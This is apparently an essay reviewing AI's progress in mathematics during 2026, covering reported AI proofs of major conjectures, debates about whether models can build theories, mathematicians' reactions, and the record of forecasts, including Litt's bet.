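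The year matters because by 1911 Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and the geometry he needed had been in print for decades. A model would therefore start with many of the ideas it needed, but not the step of treating gravity as curved space and time.

What the testers ask also matters. If they tell the model to find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have already posed Einstein's question, and the model only has to answer it. If they ask for nothing in particular, the model could work on any other problem in the physics of 1911.

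Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt at the full test. There is far less text from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so a failure might only mean that the model was weak. A success would also be open to doubt, because the training data could contain the answer in a modern preface or a wrongly dated document.

A recent cut-off date avoids most of these difficulties. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test for machine learning. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement. This is the closest thing to a result on Hassabis's question, although it covers only one technique and the agents knew what to improve.

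Mathematicians could do the same with definitions. They could take a concept introduced after a model's training ended, give the model the examples and failed theorems that led to it, and see what it produces. For uniform convergence, the material would be Cauchy's proof and the powers of x. A model could solve the problem by giving the counterexample, but it would also have to produce the new definition to match what Seidel and Stokes did.

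### A separate ability or an untrained one

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in January 2026 that language models "can't jump". In the passage Alberto quotes, he accepts that a model could prove theorems from established premises but calls it "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces new premises. He thinks this leap requires a model of the physical world grounded in the senses.

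That may be true of gravity, but it is harder to believe of uniform convergence, which people found by working out where a proof had gone wrong. Models already invent definitions. In the Unique Games proof, the model had to define a new object, the code with a noise test, before it could prove anything about it. But that object had a known purpose, and it was possible to tell when it worked. In theory-building, the purpose of a definition often becomes clear only later.

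The other possibility is that models could do much more of this work if people trained them for it or simply asked. Models' abilities have gone unnoticed before. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that within a day of OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. Until then, nobody had reason to think that an existing model could do this. The test favoured Claude Fable, since another model had just shown that all ten problems could be solved. Still, the result shows how little we can infer about a model's abilities from what it hasn't done.

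Gangloff's results also support this second view. If a few measurable features and a language model's rating capture much of what mathematicians single out, a training program could reward them. But such a reward would train a model to produce what mathematicians value now, and new theories sometimes have to change the standards people judge them by. When Georg Cantor introduced different sizes of infinity in the 1870s and 1880s, some leading mathematicians rejected the idea, and a model trained on their opinions might well have rated it poorly.

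Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, doubts that the question is only about ability. She contrasts what she calls the checklist model, in which mathematics advances when someone solves problems from a list of important ones, with her "generative encounter" model, in which there is no fixed list and the direction of mathematics depends partly on human purposes and experience. Wolfram (2026), in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, also puts human imagination at the core of pure mathematics, because it guides what people ask. If they are right, a machine could produce a good theory that never becomes part of mathematics because no mathematician takes it up. This has happened to people's theories too, so it wouldn't show that the machine lacked anything.

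For specific conjectures, the evidence favours the view that models had mostly not been trained or asked to produce them, since *PatternMiner* got useful conjectures by setting up a suitable search. There is hardly any evidence either way for whole theories. To test this, someone would have to ask strong models for definitions and research programmes, mix them with proposals by mathematicians, and have specialists rate them without knowing which came from models. That would take a few months, though finding out whether anyone still uses the definitions would take years.

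## How mathematicians judge the gap

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he saw about a 15% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. The proof came less than ten months later. Litt's errors are easy to find because he puts numbers on his forecasts more often than most mathematicians do, but many of his colleagues were just as surprised. They now disagree about how much of mathematics models can do, and part of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for.

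### Overtaken at proving

A week after the proof, Yates wrote that people would look back on it as the moment they realized AI "had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Yates compares it to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts thought no human would have played. *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026) compares the events of September to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Both comparisons suit proving better than mathematics in general, because chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, as does a race to prove a stated theorem, but other parts of mathematics, such as choosing definitions, have no winner.

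Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with a language model. In 2026, 13 were solved by the end of November, all with AI. But the count doesn't show how much the people involved contributed, and one of the 13 is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which no proof checker can confirm.

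The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. For that problem, this is a good answer to any suspicion that models had solved famous problems that happened to suit them. But Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way, so the proof shows what a strong mathematician can do with a model. The October results are better evidence about models working alone.

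On August 12, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models were probably not yet better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would produce "much more of a flood of results". Eight weeks later, OpenAI published 722 papers at once. Gowers can no longer cite the lack of a flood as evidence, but his conclusion may still be right, because a model that fails at nine problems out of ten can still produce a flood of results if someone gives it 4,000 problems.

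Few mathematicians claim that machines have overtaken people at everything. Yates says only that *producing* mathematics may stop being the bottleneck. The day before the October release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that models could generate a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They still expect the profession to survive by turning to judgement, understanding and communication.

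### Whether solving problems was ever the aim

In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on October 9, Tao (2026) argues that mathematics developed under "proof scarcity". Solving an open problem was rare and usually took real expertise, so rewarding people for it also served the more valuable aims behind it. Tao thinks the same rewards do harm now that proofs are abundant.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs had always stood in for human understanding. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown videos, would like a compelling new explanation to earn the kind of credit that a new proof used to. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and understanding its product.

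A story about a failed proof illustrates what mathematicians value. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences 12, 18 and 24, which have differences 6 and 6. He noticed that for nth powers the process always ends in copies of n!, which is 6 for cubes. Nobody had asked him about this, and he might never have looked at these differences if he had got a proof of the theorem from a machine.

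The view that mathematicians aim to understand mathematics, not just prove theorems, is older than the recent results, so it isn't a retreat in response to them. Thurston made much the same case in 1994. In January, when models had solved only minor open problems, Litt told Epoch AI that he didn't see his job as proving things. He wanted to understand them, and used theorems to test whether he did.

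The view combines a claim about value, that human understanding is what makes mathematics worthwhile, with a claim about ability, that models can't choose good questions. A model could refute the second claim as soon as next month, but no machine can refute the first. Proofs and Prompts collected reactions to the October release, including one from Nicholas Williams, who mostly keeps to the claim about value. Williams writes that the end goal must always be human understanding and that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Williams does not say that models couldn't do this, and accepts that solving problems no longer sets mathematicians apart.

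In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) wants mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics, including which mathematics is interesting, rather than ask what will happen to it. His argument is about who should decide and mostly leaves aside what models can do, so it would still hold if a model had excellent taste.

Two mathematicians warn against relying too heavily on this view. Roman Sauer, who recognized his own trick in two of OpenAI's proofs, thinks mathematicians' role will shrink if they defend only the qualities they now regard as human. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that some colleagues confuse the purpose of research with fears for their jobs, which he shares. He thinks the purpose is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. By that standard, a correct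 proof has some value even before anyone understands it.

### Uneven abilities

Tao describes AI as "astounding in some directions, while inadequate in others", both in mathematics and outside it. He attributes this to three properties of proofs: people agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can handle everything a proof needs, and there is a huge amount of good written mathematics to train on. AI companies therefore put a lot of effort into proving theorems. Tasks that lack one of these properties have improved much less.

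In January Litt also saw large differences between fields. Models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could write code to explore the possibilities. In algebraic geometry they mostly looked for a close match in the literature and took one or two steps beyond it. He thought they were weak in number theory, but that judgement was out of date by October because the quasi-Riemann proof is in that field.

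Differences between skills may last longer, though they may matter less than people expect. The contributors to FrontierMath rated each problem by how much background knowledge, careful work and creativity it required. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Litt that models did worse on problems with high ratings for background or careful work, but that the creativity rating made no difference. Litt's explanation is that a person who lacks some fact has to invent an intermediate step, whereas a model trained on the literature has already learned that step.

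This also helps explain why Litt misjudged what models needed. In August he told the magazine Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, that models still lacked many of the skills people use to do high-quality mathematics, but were so far ahead in other respects that they could often do without those skills.

Tao adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive spending on computation. OpenAI's October success rate and djbinder's count of the most-discussed problems both support this. But people have always left most open problems unsolved too, so this is weak evidence of whether people or models are better at mathematics.

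### Judgement without the failures

Some mathematicians want more information before they judge. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen of the problems in the October release, complained two days later that OpenAI had not said how it chose the problems or how often the model had failed. He thinks any serious scientific discussion of these tools requires both. Maggi (2026), in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*, is more optimistic about the tools' potential but also says people don't yet fully understand their quality and limits.

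*The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) explains why unreported failures matter. When a company says that a model solved a problem in "one shot", this most plausibly describes the attempt that succeeded, and the paper leaves out the ones that failed. The essay's author easily got ideas from models but found it hard to tell real ideas from confidently presented dead ends without reading everything.

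OpenAI has since given the number of attempts, but it hasn't listed the failures or released most of the prompts. A proof that passes Lean is correct no matter how many other attempts failed, so these omissions are no reason to doubt that models can solve hard open problems.

### Surveys and collected reactions

There seems to be no published survey of a representative sample of mathematicians on what they think models can do. The closest is a questionnaire for theoretical computer scientists about how FOCS, one of the field's two main conferences, should change now that machines prove theorems so well. Scott Aaronson advertised it alongside Braverman's essay on December 4, and the organizers were still collecting answers.

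The reactions that Proofs and Prompts gathered are the best substitute. The editors wanted the community's "gut feeling" within days of the October release, and they printed names without affiliations or career stages. Tim Santens had regarded the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Henry Bradford felt disoriented and bewildered. Xiaolei Wu woke up to find that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in group theory, which Wu had expected to happen about a year later. The contributors chose to respond to an invitation that came at a moment of shock and set no common question. A day before the release, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, had found the tone of mathematicians' responses to AI generally positive and encouraging.

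Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford called a meeting at the Royal Society on October 29. Green opened it by saying that there was potential for a golden age, "but much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. More than 750 people watched online. *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), on the blog Number 10, quotes the Society's summary, which reports more than 300 participants and describes both new possibilities and questions about how people carry out, understand and share research. A meeting like this shows what worries mathematicians, but it doesn't measure how many hold each view.

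Responses to the Caltech Mathathon, a student contest that planned to use AI on open problems, are also a poor measure of how mathematicians judge the models. One of the organizers told Quanta Magazine that about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against the contest and 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. The letter objected to low-quality papers and to companies taking credit for students' work, so someone could sign it while believing that models are extremely good at mathematics.

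### Why experts disagree

Mathematicians in different fields have seen different results from models, and Wu and Litt both reported accurately what they saw. Most of the famous problems in Wu's field were solved in a day. In algebraic geometry, Litt could still say in August that models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

Mathematicians' judgments also depend on which models they can use, and those without access to unreleased models will tend to underestimate them. Wu had often asked ChatGPT about a well-known question concerning Thompson's group F and got nowhere, but OpenAI's unreleased model then answered it. About 40 leading mathematicians attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in the summer, but it was off the record, so others don't know what they learned. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* mentions the meeting and concludes that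 models are "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians.

Several of the best-informed people have ties to AI companies. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and Buckmaster has published with him. In his introduction to Green (2026), *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Tao notes that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. The letter, from 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, warned about the speed of AI development. If the same rule applied to everyone, none of the 42 had such ties. They still thought progress was alarmingly fast, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for that opinion. Mathematicians without ties have a different interest, because their work is worth more if machines can't do it.

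### The record of forecasts

In March 2025 Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that models would not be able to write papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the papers must be in number theory, the models can receive no detailed mathematical guidance and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Litt only if his chance of losing is below 250 ÷ (250 + 750), or 25%.

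By January 2026 Litt thought 25% was a little low. In February he wrote "I now expect to lose this bet", in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, after OpenAI's ten results, although no AI paper had yet met the terms. AI had improved faster than he expected. But he had also assumed that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. He says this was definitely wrong, so the event he bet against means less than he once thought.

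Litt had been more dismissive about the Riemann hypothesis. When models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, he asked whether an AI proof of it was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also expected a proof later than it came. Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026 they still expected one in the 2040s, and that just before the proof arrived they expected it in 2035, though some of them may not have updated their forecasts. Claude, when asked about a 40-day window, put the probability of a proof at 0.05%.

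| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Litt: an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not clearly on the horizon | Proof 16 months later |
| January 2026 | Litt: within a year, models will solve many minor questions that someone found interesting enough to write down | They did |
| January 2026 | Litt: zero or one Millennium Prize Problem solved in ten years, and none by AI alone | Two solved with AI by November |
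| April 2026 | Tao, in Quanta Magazine: AI tools will let people solve thousands of problems at once | OpenAI tried about 4,000, with 372 groups of results |
| July 2026 | Metaculus: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | Proof four months later |

A 15% forecast is not wrong just because the event happens. But if Litt's 15% had been spread evenly over ten years, the chance of a proof in the first ten months would have been only about 1.3% (1 − 0.85^(1/12)). The big misses were also underestimates, including Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, which was far too low.

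Aaronson was one exception. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked, at dinner the evening before the Riemann announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things, since AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the proof, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The problem asks whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

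Sceptics were much better at describing current models than at predicting future ones. OpenAI's announcement about ten Erdős problems in October 2025 deserved the scepticism it received. But even an accurate list of a model's weaknesses was a poor guide to the next few years. Litt said that people were greatly exaggerating what models could do in March 2025, but that many of the same claims had become true by August 2026.

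### Claims about theory-building

Mathematicians now often say that models don't build theories. The best reason to trust this more than earlier claims about proofs is Tao's explanation that AI became good at proving because a program can quickly reward a correct proof. No program can reward a good definition as quickly. This explains both the successes and the gap, whereas if models weren't creative enough, we would have expected them to fail at proving too.

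The best reason to distrust current explanations of the gap is that earlier ones also sounded good. In July 2025 Litt listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data as obstacles to AI research in mathematics. He allowed that some of these might soon be solved, and models did high-quality research within about a year. In January he listed what would impress him next: an interesting new definition, good taste in questions, a newly conjectured phenomenon, a theory, or a technique without a precursor. The code in the Unique Games proof is a plausible example of such a technique, and *PatternMiner* has produced useful conjectures, but nobody has yet pointed to a theory created by a model.

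Inventing a major theory is also a demanding test. When Litt asked in February whether a model could invent the notion of a scheme, a concept that transformed algebraic geometry, he added, "Could I? Could you?" Most mathematicians never create a theory of that importance, so a model that hasn't done so may still be as good at theory-building as most of them. Litt doesn't think theory-building has any mystical quality that would keep models from ever doing it.

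Statements about what models do today can therefore largely be trusted, at least in areas that specialists have examined. Predictions that theory-building will stay human for many years are much less reliable, because they infer future weakness from present weakness, as the failed prediction about the Riemann hypothesis did. Tao's argument about rewards makes such a prediction more plausible, but the argument would be much weaker if someone found a good way to score definitions or if skill at proving carried over to theory-building.

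In January, Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would involve objects and theories that did not yet exist. Alpöge's outline suggests that the proof makes ingenious use of known ones, in which case Litt overestimated what the problem required. But nobody has read most of the Lean proof, so it may contain a new theory that mathematicians have not yet found.
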